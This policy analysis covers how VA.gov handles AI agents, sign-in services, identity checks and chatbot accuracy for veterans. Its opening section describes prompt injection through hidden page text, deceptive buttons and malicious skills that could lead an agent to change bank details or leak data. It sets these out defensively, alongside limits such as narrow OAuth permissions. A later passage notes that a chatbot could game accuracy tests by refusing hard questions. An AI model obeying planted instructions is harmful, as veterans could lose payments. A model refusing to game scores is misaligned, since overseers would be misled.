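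VA writes most of the public text on its own site, so the risk of an agent being misled comes mainly from other pages it reads during the same task. Those pages can mislead an agent through their design as well as through hidden text. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research showing that manipulative page designs steer agents more readily than they steer people. A paid claims company could exploit this with a large button that looks like the next step in a VA application.

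AI companies train their models to ignore such instructions and use other software to screen for them. These defenses stop many attacks but may miss some, so it is safer to limit what a fooled agent can do. An agent whose API permission covers only address changes can't use it to redirect a payment. VA could also ask the veteran to approve any change to her bank details through a channel the agent doesn't control.

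A skill offers weaker protection. VA could write "never change direct deposit details during an address change", and a good model would usually comply, but other text the agent reads could override that instruction. Anthropic also warns that a malicious skill could lead an agent to leak data or take actions its user never intended, and recommends installing skills only from trusted sources. If VA publishes skills, it will need one official, well-known place for them, because a scammer could easily offer a free "VA benefits helper" skill.

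### Bot filters and the "security wrapper"

Websites try to block harmful bots with filters that look for signs of automation, such as many requests from one internet address, text that appears in a field all at once, or a mouse pointer that never moves. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested could be identified by their unnatural typing and missing mouse movements.

A veteran's AI agent can look just like an attacker. A criminal with a list of stolen passwords might use automated browsers in a data center to sign in to thousands of VA accounts, and an AI company whose agents help thousands of veterans would reach their accounts the same way. If VA blocks both, veterans lose a service that some of them rely on, perhaps because a disability makes the site hard to use, but admitting both lets criminals reach bank details and medical records.

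AI companies can have their agents sign each request with a cryptographic key. A signature is much harder to fake than a declared name, so VA could tell which company's software sent the request. VA still wouldn't know whether the veteran had asked for the change or a hidden instruction had misled the agent.

Jordan and colleagues point out that when a filter blocks an AI agent, the veteran using it may learn only that the task didn't finish, not that the site blocked it. They accept that some barriers exist for good reasons. VA could keep a strict filter and still return a plain message that automated access isn't allowed on that page, with a phone number to call.

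The "security wrapper" that Schwartz compared to commercial banks' protections applies here. He called it a "game changer", but Will's article doesn't name the cybersecurity companies behind it or explain what it does or costs.

The description best fits a commercial service that inspects each request to the website before it reaches VA's servers. Such services usually absorb floods of traffic, block known attacks and filter bots. If that is what VA has bought, it should help against criminals with stolen passwords. It would do much less about hidden instructions, because the agent reads those on another site and then sends VA a normal request from a signed-in account. Banks partly address that kind of risk with extra checks when someone changes an address or adds a payee. Schwartz's comparison with banking might include such checks, but he didn't mention any.

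The wrapper could also prevent agents from using the skills. OIT might write good instructions for changing an address, test them inside VA's network, and publish them without realizing that the wrapper blocks most outside agents at the sign-in page. To find out, OIT would have to test each skill from a home internet connection, using the commercial agents veterans use.

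## Signing in, proving identity and acting for a veteran

An agent that gets through VA's security wrapper must still get past the sign-in page, which is designed for one person using one account. The page involves two checks. Authentication confirms that the person signing in holds the password, phone or other credential tied to an existing account, and identity verification confirms that the account holder is who they say they are.

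A person can pass one check and fail the other. A thief who opens an account in a veteran's name with his own phone and password can authenticate every time, but identity verification should stop him at the start. A veteran who proved her identity years ago but has since lost her phone will have trouble authenticating.

### From a new account to a private record

People now need a CLEAR, ID.me or Login.gov account to sign in to VA.gov, according to VA. The government runs Login.gov, and private companies run the other two. In 2025, VA removed two older options, the My HealtheVet sign-in on March 5 and DS Logon, a Defense Department account, on November 18. The Technology Modernization Fund helped pay for the change, which moved millions of veterans to the newer services.

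Suppose the former truck driver, who has never enrolled in VA health care, also has no account and chooses Login.gov. He enters an email address that only he uses, confirms it, and creates a password of at least 12 characters. He also sets up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code from an app on his phone. He can now sign in, but VA hasn't yet verified his identity.

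Next he verifies his identity by entering his Social Security number, photographing his driver's license and giving a phone number in his name. VA says this often takes about 10 minutes and that he won't normally have to repeat it, although it may ask people to verify again every several years.

Login.gov then sends VA his identity information, which VA has to match to the right person in its own records. Systems like this usually compare details such as name, date of birth and Social Security number. If someone typed the wrong birth date into his VA record in 2003, he could prove his identity and still not reach that record. Once the match succeeds, later visits require only authentication.

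People who can't do this on a phone can verify their identity at a post office for Login.gov, or at some UPS Stores or by video call for ID.me. VA says veterans abroad can use ID.me or CLEAR, and those without a Social Security number need ID.me and a US passport. An account is optional. The driver could apply for health care by phone, by mail or in person without affecting his eligibility.

VA's instructions differ on which documents Login.gov accepts. Its page about verifying identity lists a driver's license or other state ID, and its page about creating an account adds the US passport book. An AI assistant that found only the first page could send a veteran with a passport but no state ID to the wrong service.

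### Single sign-on and magic links

Will lists "single sign-on" and "magic links" among the features of the November update without defining either.

Single sign-on lets a person use one account for several websites. When the driver chooses Login.gov, VA.gov sends his browser there. After he signs in, Login.gov sends the browser back with a one-time code, and VA's server exchanges the code for a digitally signed message that identifies him. VA never receives his password. If he then opens another site that uses Login.gov, he may get in without typing his password again.

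VA.gov already worked roughly like this before November, so the update may just have extended the same sign-in to more of VA's sites and apps. The update doesn't mean VA has settled on one provider, since it had added a third only a month earlier.

A magic link is a web address containing a long random code that works once and soon expires. A site sends it by email or text, and whoever opens it can sign in or open a particular page without a password. Opening the link proves that the person has access to that inbox or phone, but not who they are.

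VA probably can't rely on emailed links alone to open medical records. The digital identity guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, don't allow email as a second proof at sign-in, because an email account may be protected only by a password. VA may instead use the links to take people straight to a task, where they sign in as usual, or to move them from a computer to a phone partway through an identity check.

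Either use would save time but create security risks. VA and other agencies have spent years telling people to distrust links in unexpected messages, and scammers can imitate VA's messages. An AI agent with access to a veteran's email could also open a magic link meant for her. If the link signs people in, the agent could then enter her VA account, even if she had only given it permission to read her email.

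### What CLEAR adds

VA announced the CLEAR pilot on October 7, 2026. *VA piloting CLEAR identity verification on its website* (Will, 2026) reported that the VA service is free and separate from the airport identity lanes CLEAR is best known for. The company checks biometrics, a government ID and outside data sources. VA tells people who sign up online to have a smartphone with a front-facing camera, so the biometric check probably compares a live picture of their face with their ID photo.

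Veterans can sign up through CLEAR on a smartphone or at its locations in six VA medical centers. Schwartz told Will in November that thousands of veterans who had never had a VA.gov account had signed up through CLEAR, particularly at the in-person kiosks.

If that is right, the kiosks reached people whom VA's website hadn't. But "thousands" is vague, and even 10,000 sign-ups would be less than 0.1% of the about 17 million veterans VA serves. Schwartz also didn't say how many people tried and failed.

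The result may have more to do with location than with CLEAR. Someone waiting for an appointment at a medical center has time to spare and is probably carrying an ID. VA could test this by putting Login.gov enrollment desks in six similar medical centers and comparing the results with CLEAR's. VA and CLEAR say they will consider expanding the pilot once they have its results, and the comparison would be worth making before any expansion. GovCIO, the contractor that promoted its VA.gov work in November, is the pilot's prime contractor, so it has an interest in expansion too.

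According to the announcement Will quotes, health information stays within VA and CLEAR doesn't sell biometric or sensitive personal data. CLEAR could still keep biometric data without breaking that promise. It also maintains the account, so it will ordinarily know that a person uses VA and when they sign in, even if it never sees a medical record.

### OMB's Login.gov memo

On August 31, 2026, five weeks before VA announced the pilot, OMB told agencies in memorandum M-26-18 to make Login.gov the "universal sign-on" for public services. According to FedScoop's *OMB issues anticipated memo enforcing Login-dot-gov use* (2026), Login.gov had existed since 2017, and Congress had already required agencies to use a shared sign-in platform.

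The memo covers public-facing agency websites where people sign in. OMB encourages agencies to follow it for mobile apps but doesn't require them to. The Department of War and the intelligence agencies don't have to offer Login.gov.

OMB requires agencies to offer Login.gov as an option for authentication. For identity verification, they must use Login.gov's service unless they determine that it doesn't meet the needs of a particular service's users, risks or operations. An agency that can't offer Login.gov on time must explain why in a notice to OMB, with a personal certification from the agency's head, and share the notice with Congress.

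Agencies can keep commercial services alongside Login.gov if those services meet needs that Login.gov can't fully meet, or if dropping them would burden a large group of people who already rely on them. Agencies must phase out the rest and promote Login.gov as the default for new accounts wherever it can serve the people concerned.

VA already offers Login.gov, so the difficult part is justifying ID.me and CLEAR. VA has a good case for ID.me, because many veterans use it and it serves people without Social Security numbers. The case for CLEAR is weaker because it had no established users on VA.gov before October, so VA would have to show that it meets a need Login.gov can't. CLEAR's kiosks might meet such a need if they reach veterans who fail online verification and live far from a participating post office.

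VA doesn't seem to be promoting Login.gov as the default either. Its instructions list CLEAR, ID.me and Login.gov in alphabetical order and tell people to choose. OMB set no separate date for that requirement, so VA isn't necessarily late. These are the dates OMB did set, counted from August 31, 2026:

| Deadline | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2026 | Agencies | Give OMB a list of public websites where people sign in |
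| November 29, 2026 | GSA | Start regular meetings with agencies that use Login.gov |
| December 29, 2026 | NIST | Publish help for agencies on assessing identity risks |
| February 27, 2027 | GSA | Publish a guide to using Login.gov, and report on digital credentials, such as proof of veteran status |
| April 28, 2027 | Agencies | Assess the risks of each service and choose how strict its checks should be |
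| August 31, 2027 | Agencies | Offer Login.gov on websites for "high impact" services, or send OMB the notice |
| End of February 2028 | Agencies | Report how many people use each sign-in option on those websites, and how well it performs |
| August 31, 2028 | Agencies | Offer Login.gov on all other covered websites, or send the notice |

The 2028 report could be the most useful item for VA. OMB suggests tracking how many people pass, how many give up and how long they take. With those figures for all three services, VA could use data to assess CLEAR instead of guessing.

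The administration's case for one service rests mainly on cost and convenience. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the government often pays to verify the same person several times, sometimes paying companies to check details against records it already has. The fact sheet also says people should never have to leave the .gov domain to deal with the government. Two of VA's three options currently send them to a private company.

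The savings are plausible, but relying on one provider also carries risks. If every veteran used Login.gov, a day-long outage would stop all of them from refilling prescriptions online, whereas now those with ID.me accounts could still do so.

### Carrying an identity from America.gov to VA

The memo came a month before Trump made Login.gov the sign-in service for America.gov. FedScoop reports that Login.gov will also verify people who apply for passports on America.gov. *GSA taps White House design team to revamp Login.gov* (Konkel, 2026) reports that the National Design Studio is helping GSA redesign Login.gov, although GSA decides which changes to make.

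At the launch, Mehmet Oz presented a plan for agencies to share Login.gov's identity checks. If VA joined it, the driver could prove his identity while applying for a passport, and VA could accept the same check months later when he applied for health care. Under the memo, VA would choose how strong a check it needs and should then accept any suitable Login.gov service at that level. If VA wanted more protection against fraud, OMB would prefer it to add controls to its own systems rather than reject the account.

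This would save him perhaps 10 minutes, and he wouldn't have to photograph his license. It wouldn't show that he served in Iraq or meets VA's discharge requirements. A digital credential for veteran status, one of the ideas GSA has to report on by February, could help prove part of that, but nobody has committed to building one.

Veterans who chose another service, such as those who signed up at a CLEAR kiosk in October, will need a Login.gov account to use signed-in services on America.gov, and will probably have to prove their identity again. OMB has asked GSA to explore letting Login.gov accept checks that commercial services have already done. GSA has until August 2027, but America.gov's signed-in services could arrive before then.

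OMB also wants agencies to use details passed along by Login.gov, with the person's consent, to fill in forms and update accounts. This could quickly correct an old address in the mechanic's VA profile or replace a correct address with an outdated one, depending on which record she updated last.

### The privacy argument

Trump has promised that there will be no central system of records but, as Bureaucracy Times objected, that promise doesn't cover the logs that a shared sign-in service creates.

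Login.gov is large enough for this to matter. GSA's *Login.gov Program Roadmap (Interim)* (2026) reports more than 180 million accounts and 500 million sign-ins a year, across 54 agencies and states. That averages about three sign-ins per account, so most people's sign-in records are short for now. They would get longer if people usually signed in through America.gov.

GSA designed Login.gov to give each agency a different identifier for the same person, so two agencies can't match their users by comparing those identifiers. But agencies that verify identity usually also receive Social Security numbers, which are the same at every agency and can be used to match people. Login.gov itself has to keep track of where it sent each person, whatever identifiers the agencies see.

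The government has a good reason to keep logs, because investigators need a record if a thief signs in to a veteran's account and changes her bank details. A shared service can also detect the same thief trying accounts at several agencies, which no single agency could do. The roadmap includes sharing such fraud signals between agencies.

It also includes sharing people's profiles and updates to their details. Two years earlier, the *Login.gov roadmap* (2024) promised that user data was "not used for any purpose unrelated to identity verification". Filling in forms with that data is harmless enough if the person agrees, but it is arguably an unrelated purpose, and GSA should explain whether the promise still holds.

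Keeping several providers divides the sign-in logs among them. If a veteran uses ID.me for VA and Login.gov for Social Security, a company holds some of her records and the government holds the rest, so neither has them all. Some people will trust GSA, which runs Login.gov, more than a company with a commercial interest in identity data, and others won't. OMB's memo leaves less room for that choice. Login.gov's notice *New policy coming soon* also describes a limit of one identity-verified account per user, which would prevent people from using multiple verified Login.gov accounts to keep their records separate.

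The danger from the logs depends on GSA's rules, particularly how long it keeps sign-in records, who can search them, and whether another agency needs a warrant to get them. Separation between agencies also depends on the people in charge. FedScoop reports that Sam Corcos, Login.gov's acting head, is also the Treasury Department's chief information officer. There is no sign that he has misused either job, but a published record of every outside request for the logs would be more reassuring than a general promise.

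### People who act for a veteran

VA has long let one person act for another. A veteran can appoint an accredited representative to prepare and file claims, using VA Form 21-22 for a veterans organization or 21-22a for an attorney or claims agent. VA checks the character of attorneys and claims agents before accrediting them, and claims agents must also pass an exam. The veteran can end the appointment at any time.

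A veteran whose daughter only wants to ask about his claim can use VA Form 21-0845 to let VA discuss his information with her. He can limit what information the form covers and set an end date. If a veteran can't manage his own money, VA can appoint a fiduciary to receive his benefits and spend them on his needs.

In each case, VA knows that someone else is involved and what that person may do. Online, a caregiver can instead use the veteran's login. VA describes multifactor authentication as a way to make sure only the account holder can use the account, but a caregiver can read the code off her husband's phone, and VA then records that he signed in.

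OMB's memo doesn't apply to websites for services used only by organizations or by people acting for someone else. VA.gov also serves people acting for themselves, so VA must offer them Login.gov but can decide whether to offer it to representatives. VA could therefore build a separate sign-in for caregivers that doesn't follow the memo, although OMB encourages agencies to use Login.gov for representatives too.

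The exception refers to "individuals acting on behalf of another individual", and an AI agent isn't an individual. OMB doesn't mention AI agents. VA's accreditation rules don't fit AI agents either. An LLM could probably pass the claims agent exam, but VA also needs someone it can discipline for fabricating an injury.

### Three ways to let an agent in

Suppose the mechanic wants her agent to check her claim every week and send any documents VA requests. She could give the agent her password, let it work in a browser where she has already signed in, or grant it limited permission through OAuth, a widely used standard for letting a program use part of someone's account with another service.

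| | Password | Open browser session | OAuth permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything in her account, and perhaps other agencies' sites | Everything she can open on VA.gov while signed in | Only the records and actions she approved |
| How long it lasts | Until she changes the password | Until she signs out or the session expires | Until it expires or she cancels it |
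| What VA sees | The mechanic | The mechanic | The company's software, acting for the mechanic |
| How she stops it | Change the password and end any open sessions | Sign out | Cancel that permission and keep her password |

Sharing her password is the worst way for a veteran to give an agent access. A Login.gov password could open her Social Security account as well as her VA one. The agent would also need her one-time code at every sign-in, so she would get used to handing over codes on request, which is what phone scammers want. Passkeys, which VA lists as an option for CLEAR accounts, largely prevent this because they are secrets stored on a device or in a password manager and she can't type them into a chat.

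The open session is better because the veteran signs in herself and can watch the agent. It also works on any page of VA.gov without new software from VA. But the agent can see her bank details and messages to her doctor, even though it needs only her claim. If it submits a false statement, VA's records will show that she submitted it.

With OAuth, the agent's company sends the veteran to a VA page that lists the access it wants, such as permission to read her claims. She signs in there and approves. VA gives the company a one-time code, which its server exchanges for a token, a string of characters that grants limited access. The agent attaches the token to each request, and VA checks that it hasn't expired and covers that action, so an agent approved only to read her claims can't get her medical records.

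VA already uses this method for the APIs it offers to outside developers, and its claims API has separate permissions for reading and writing. The agent could keep permission to read all year and ask for permission to write only when it had a document to send. Even then, a permission as broad as "writing claims" may let the agent do more than upload a letter, and she might not realize that when she clicks "approve".

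OAuth also works only where VA offers an API. VA doesn't appear to let outside software change a mailing address through one, so the mechanic would still have to use the open session to update hers after her move. If VA wants veterans to use agents safely, adding narrow permissions for more tasks would help more than writing more skills.

VA could also match the strength of the check to the task. OMB has asked GSA to explore requiring stronger identity verification for riskier transactions, and the same approach would suit AI agents. An agent could use a long-lasting permission to look up a clinic appointment, but the veteran would have to personally confirm a new bank account number on their phone.

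### Whether VA allows it

VA's sign-in instructions don't mention AI agents. VA vets the companies that use its APIs, but an agent in a browser bypasses that vetting.

Federal websites usually warn people at sign-in against unauthorized use. These general warnings don't settle whether the mechanic's agent is unauthorized when she has authorized it but VA hasn't. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled on a similar situation in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, had its users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts. The court held that Power broke the federal computer fraud law by continuing after Facebook had told it to stop.

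The ruling suggests that a veteran's consent might not protect an AI company if VA objected, but it came from one appeals court and concerned a private website, so it doesn't decide what VA can do. VA hasn't publicly objected to anyone, and Schwartz's talk of building skills suggests it isn't inclined to.

Signatures are a separate problem. People who file a disability claim certify that their statements are true, and a false statement can have serious consequences, but an agent can tick the certification box in a fraction of a second. VA could require the veteran to tick it herself on a screen that shows all her answers. She might not read them, though many people don't read paper forms before signing them either.

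## Wrong answers, testing and oversight

A veteran can catch some of an agent's mistakes by reading a form before signing it. Mistakes in an answer are harder to catch, especially when everything in the answer is true but it leaves out something important.

### What a missing sentence can cost

Disability compensation usually dates from the day VA receives the claim, so veterans who spend months collecting evidence before filing can lose money. They can protect an earlier date with an intent to file, a short notice that a claim is coming. They can submit it online, by phone, by mail or in person. They then have a year to file the claim, and if VA approves it, VA can backdate payments to the date of the notice.

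Suppose the former truck driver has had PTSD since he left Iraq. On December 10, 2026, he asks an AI assistant how to claim compensation on paper. Its answer includes the correct form number and mailing address and a sensible list of medical records to collect, but leaves out the option of submitting an intent to file. Collecting the records takes him six months. VA receives the claim on June 15, 2027, and eventually rates him 70% disabled.

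Because payments accrue from the first day of the month after the start date, his begin on July 1, 2027. With an intent to file on the day he asked, they would have begun on January 1. The loss is simple to calculate:

money lost = months lost × monthly rate

A veteran with a 70% rating and no dependents receives $1,808.45 a month under the 2026 rates (Greenwood, 2026, *When will December 2026 VA disability payments arrive?*). Congress has approved a 3.6% increase effective December 1, 2026 (Blake, 2026, *Veterans disability benefits are increasing next year*). That brings the rate to about $1,873.55, so a six-month delay would cost this veteran about $11,241. The same delay would cost about $1,121 at a 10% rating and about $24,482 at 100%.

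The risk is smaller online, because starting the form on VA.gov counts as an intent to file. But VA's filing instructions put the advice about gathering evidence under a heading on how to prepare before starting, and explain only further down that people can save an unfinished form and keep the original date. An assistant that followed this order could tell the driver to spend six months on his records and then go online, and he would lose the same $11,241. He would do better to start the form first and collect the records afterwards.

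He also has no account yet. VA says on its page about intents to file that the automatic date requires signing in with an identity-verified account, but its filing instructions omit this. An assistant that retrieved only the instructions would miss a condition that affects him. If he can't verify his identity that day, he can phone VA.

An assistant could also easily confuse VA's two separate one-year limits. The driver has a year after his intent to file to submit the claim, and up to a year after VA receives the claim to send evidence. If he confused them and VA received his claim in January 2028, his intent to file would have expired and he would lose 13 months of payments, or about $24,356 before any further rate increase.

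Not everyone would lose money. Under VA's *Disability compensation effective dates*, a veteran who claims within a year of leaving active service can often get a start date right after leaving, even without an intent to file. But an intent to file for disability compensation doesn't protect the date of a pension claim, so a veteran who wants both benefits needs one for each.

### The inspector general's reviews of staff tools

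The harm that AI tools do depends on how often they make such mistakes and how serious each one is. VA warns people that its helpdesk chatbot may be inaccurate, but the warning doesn't show how often it is wrong. Official reviewers have looked at other VA AI tools, mostly ones for staff.

VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), an independent watchdog within the department, began reviewing generative AI in VA health care in October 2025. It warned of a risk to patient safety in a preliminary memo on January 15, 2026, and published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), on June 11. The review covered two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which VA staff can use with patients' information.

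The inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. They also used Copilot Chat to go through material such as interview transcripts, then checked its output against the originals. They examined VA's controls but didn't measure how often the tools were wrong.

Those controls were weak. VA couldn't measure how widely clinicians used the tools and had no label for medical records that AI had helped to write. Staff also shared prompts that VA hadn't vetted. The inspectors found 135 prompts in an app that two employees had built for sharing them. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. At the time, neither tool could search the web, so their medical information was out of date. VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat.

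The inspectors also searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for mentions of AI and found none. This is not reassuring, because the system had no category for AI, and a safety manager might well record what happened to the patient without noting that a chat tool had written part of the file.

The inspectors took their error rates from a 2025 study of AI-written clinical documentation by Elham Asgari and colleagues. The AI invented material at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the inventions were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. It also left out 3.5% of the sentences containing relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.7% for major inventions and 0.6% for major omissions. A test that looked only for false statements would have missed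 many of the serious errors, including omissions like the driver's missing intent to file. The percentages don't apply to benefits, because summarizing a supplied record is a different task from finding the right rule among thousands of web pages.

VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. VA OIG rejected the comparison because chat tools combine sources into new text instead of finding links. VA then agreed in principle with the recommendation to define permitted clinical uses, and fully with two more, on safeguards and on monitoring. It plans to issue guidance by April 2027 that includes testing before deployment and penalties for misuse. After the January memo, it had already added a patient safety representative to the group that assesses AI for its health system.

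Only some of this applies to VA.gov. The driver has never read the rules, so he can't check an answer the way a doctor can check a draft note against the visit she just had with a patient. That is a reason to hold a public tool to a higher standard of accuracy than a staff tool. The finding about missing reports applies even more strongly to VA.gov, because a veteran who never learns that he lost six months of compensation can't report the error. The risk to medical records is lower for now, since people use VA's chatbot without signing in.

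The dispute over search engines will also recur with chatbots, because a chatbot that writes an answer about start dates does what the inspectors described, even if it links to the right page.

### The rules for high-impact AI

VA OIG's main complaint about safeguards was about how VA had classified the tools. OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that seriously affect such things as people's rights, health and safety, or access to government services.

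VA put Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes, in that category, so the scribe had to meet the extra requirements. VA left out VA GPT and Copilot Chat, which therefore didn't have to meet them, although most of the clinical prompts that the inspectors found were for similar work.

VA OIG lists seven safeguards that VA applies to high-impact AI. The right-hand column below is an illustration of how each might work for a benefits chatbot, not a VA plan:

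| Safeguard | What it could mean for a benefits chatbot |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Ask it veterans' questions and mark the answers against VA's rules |
| Impact assessment | Work out who would lose what from a wrong answer, such as six months of compensation |
| Ongoing monitoring | Repeat the test whenever the model or VA's pages change |
| Staff training | Teach the people who run it to spot a misleading omission |
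| Human oversight | Let staff take over a conversation or switch off a topic |
| Remedies or appeals | Give veterans a way to report a bad answer and seek a remedy |
| Feedback from users and the public | Ask veterans what went wrong, including those who gave up |

The remedy is the hardest of these to provide, because correcting the chatbot does nothing for someone who has already missed a date.

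Whether the chatbot counts as high-impact depends on whose decisions the definition covers. VA could argue that the chatbot's output isn't the basis for any decision, because claims staff decide who gets benefits and don't consult it. But the driver decides when to file, and the chatbot's answer may be his only basis for that decision. The definition covers "actions" as well as decisions, which gives some support for including the driver's choice, though OMB may have meant only the government's actions.

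VA has a reasonable case for the narrower reading while the chatbot mainly explains benefits and directs people to pages. That case will weaken if the chatbot starts using signed-in veterans' records to advise them on their own claims, as VA plans. VA could also avoid the argument by applying the safeguards anyway, since the classification doesn't stop an agency from testing a tool it regards as low-risk.

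The memo governs how federal agencies use AI, so these rules don't cover ChatGPT on a veteran's phone. If VA used the same OpenAI model in its own chatbot, the rules would apply to that use. The agencies that run America.gov, not VA, would classify that site's AI. Trump promises in his order that the platform's AI will be accurate, but veterans would learn more about who is supposed to check it from an entry in a public inventory.

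VA already publishes such an inventory. It lists 367 uses of AI, and VA classed 215 of them (about 59%) as high-impact, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). VA had reported 40 uses for 2023 and 229 for 2024. The totals show that VA is willing to call AI high-impact, but a tool that thousands of employees use every day counts the same as a small pilot.

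The totals also don't show how VA classifies the tools on its website. VA reported the 367 uses in December 2025, eight months before it released the new helpdesk chatbot. Even if the list includes an early version, it can't show how VA classifies the one veterans now use. The next inventory should include that classification, and the new search's too if AI runs it. If VA lists either as not high-impact, publishing the reason would help.

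### Errors in the claims system

Much of the political argument about AI at VA concerns the software that staff use after a claim arrives. U.S. Medicine reported that VA uses AI to find information in veterans' evidence folders and to fill out the toxic exposure memos that PACT Act claims need.

At a House subcommittee hearing on July 13, 2026, Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat, said that VA's automation and AI pilots often produced incorrect information and slowed the work. She said some claims examiners felt more like an "unpaid software tester". She also objected that staff cuts had affected 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, leaving fewer people to check the software's output. FedScoop reported her remarks in *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

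Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, answered that a trained VA employee decides every disability claim and that the tools only support those decisions. He had reason to want the help, because about 600,000 claims were pending and 80% of them were waiting for evidence.

His answer addresses who makes the decision, but Budzinski had complained about what that person has to work with. If software misses a page in a 2,000-page file, an examiner who trusts its summary can deny the claim in good faith. The examiner can catch the error only if they have time to check the file, and Budzinski said VA punishes employees who miss production targets. Tom Barrett, the subcommittee's Republican chair, also wanted a guarantee that a human always decides, so the parties disagreed less about that principle than about whether VA had enough staff to follow it.

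Orifici also spoke only of disability claims. In April 2026, VA OIG reported on automated decisions about compensation for survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. Almost all the decisions and notification letters it examined had legal or procedural problems. FedScoop puts the number at 8,000 and says they omitted favorable findings and summarized the evidence incompletely. The report shows that VA can release an automated system that makes the same mistake thousands of times, but it isn't evidence about chatbots, because this kind of automation may follow fixed rules without an LLM.

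The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, testified at the same hearing. Its written statement, *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), draws on GAO's work from September 2015 to June 2026, inspector general reports and VA's public documents. GAO ran no new tests of AI tools for the statement. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, said AI held substantial promise but that even the designers of generative systems may not fully understand how those systems produce an output. This could make errors hard for VA to detect, and could complicate an appeal if a veteran can't find out what led to the decision.

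VA expects generative AI to eventually help sort documents and carry out "preliminary adjudication", a first pass at deciding a claim. Thomas recommended GAO's framework for AI accountability, which covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. He had reason to doubt VA's follow-through, because by July 2026 it had fully implemented only 28 of the 43 recommendations GAO had made on disability compensation since 2021. VA officials had earlier told GAO that they were working to meet OMB's 2025 requirements but had trouble getting the computing resources and funding they needed.

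GAO was more positive about a fraud model that flags suspicious changes to veterans' bank details for investigators. VA says one or two in every 1,000 direct deposit changes are fraudulent. If that rate applied to the 43,521 changes made on VA.gov in November 2026, between 44 and 87 would have been attempts to steal a veteran's payments. Flagging fraud is a better first use of AI than deciding claims, because an investigator reviews each flagged change and a false alarm should cause only a delay rather than the loss of a benefit.

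In April, VA officials told lawmakers that errors had not increased as AI use grew, but Democrats disputed this (Government Executive, *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, 2026). By November, VA employees were describing an automated tool whose mistakes can delay or deny benefits (Hogan, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, 2026).

The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, found in one of VA's weekly claims reports that staff had decided about 94% of individual medical issues correctly over three months. VA's target is 98%. For whole claims, accuracy was 84%. The two accuracy figures are roughly consistent, since a claim with three issues, each with a 94% chance of being decided correctly, would be entirely correct about 83% of the time (0.94³ ≈ 0.83).

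The War Horse also reported that accuracy was at its highest in two years. That seems to conflict with the word "soar" in Hogan's headline, though the two articles may cover different periods. More important, an average for all claims can't isolate the effect of a tool. Accuracy could rise because of better training even if the software caused errors in some claims. VA could measure the tool's effect by having reviewers check similar claims processed with and without it, without knowing which are which.

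### When an outside assistant gets VA's page wrong

A veteran can challenge a decision if VA's claims system makes a mistake. But if ChatGPT doesn't mention the intent to file, VA has done nothing the veteran can appeal, and a private company's bad advice doesn't change the date their benefits start.

Relying on wrong advice often doesn't entitle someone to benefits, even when the advice came from the government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy employee had asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability annuity. The office gave him outdated information, so he earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that the wrong advice didn't entitle him to payments that the law didn't allow.

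Veterans have one possible way around this. Under 38 U.S.C. 503, the secretary of veterans affairs may grant relief when an administrative error by the federal government or its employees has kept someone from receiving benefits. A veteran misled by VA's own chatbot could request this relief, and perhaps so could one misled by America.gov, but the secretary doesn't have to grant it. Congress wrote the law long before either chatbot existed, so it is uncertain whether an omission by either one would count as an administrative error, though an omission by ChatGPT almost certainly wouldn't.

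The driver could try to sue the AI company, but in practice he bears the loss. He would probably have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that he reasonably relied on the answer, and that he would have filed his intent in December if the assistant had mentioned it. AI companies warn users to check important information, and their terms usually limit what they will pay. A lawyer might also cost more than the $11,241 he lost.

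If an accredited representative made the same mistake, VA could investigate and, in a serious enough case, cancel the accreditation, and the veteran would know whom to complain about. Thomas warned that it can be hard to identify who is accountable for decisions involving generative AI. With an outside assistant, a search company may have supplied the page, other software may have split it up, and an LLM may have written the answer.

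Blame should depend on what was available to the assistant. If VA states the rule clearly near the top of a page and the assistant omits it, the AI company is at fault. If VA puts the advice to gather evidence ahead of the advice about dates, or hides a question inside an accordion, it shares the fault even if every sentence on the page is correct. Only VA can fix its page, and it could do so in an afternoon by telling people at the start of the instructions to begin the online form, or send an intent to file, before they gather evidence.

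In every case, a veteran may have trouble proving what an AI tool told him. Under America.gov's privacy policy, the site saves no conversations, which protects veterans' privacy but means the site has no record of the chatbot's answers. A veteran who plans to act on an AI tool's answer should save a dated copy and ask an accredited representative or VA's benefits hotline to confirm anything that involves a deadline.

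### Measures VA could publish

VA could publish an accuracy figure for the AI tools that veterans use. Its weekly claims report is a good precedent, since VA has kept publishing an accuracy figure there that has been below its target for more than a decade.

The most useful figure would be the share of answers that are correct. Claims staff and accredited representatives could write 400 questions in the words veterans use, with a list of what each answer must include. An answer to the driver's question would fail if it omitted the start date, even if the rest was accurate. Reviewers should count harmful errors separately from minor ones. They should also count refusals, because a chatbot can avoid mistakes by refusing to answer difficult questions.

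If the chatbot got 360 of the 400 right, its score would be 90%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Measuring the rate of harmful errors would take more questions, because they are rarer. Even if reviewers found none in 400 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75% (3 ÷ 400), or about 750 harmful answers per 100,000 questions.

The average could also hide a group that gets much worse answers. National Guard members, survivors and veterans living abroad face unusual rules, so VA should report their results separately. It should also keep some test questions secret, or its contractors may tune the chatbot to them.

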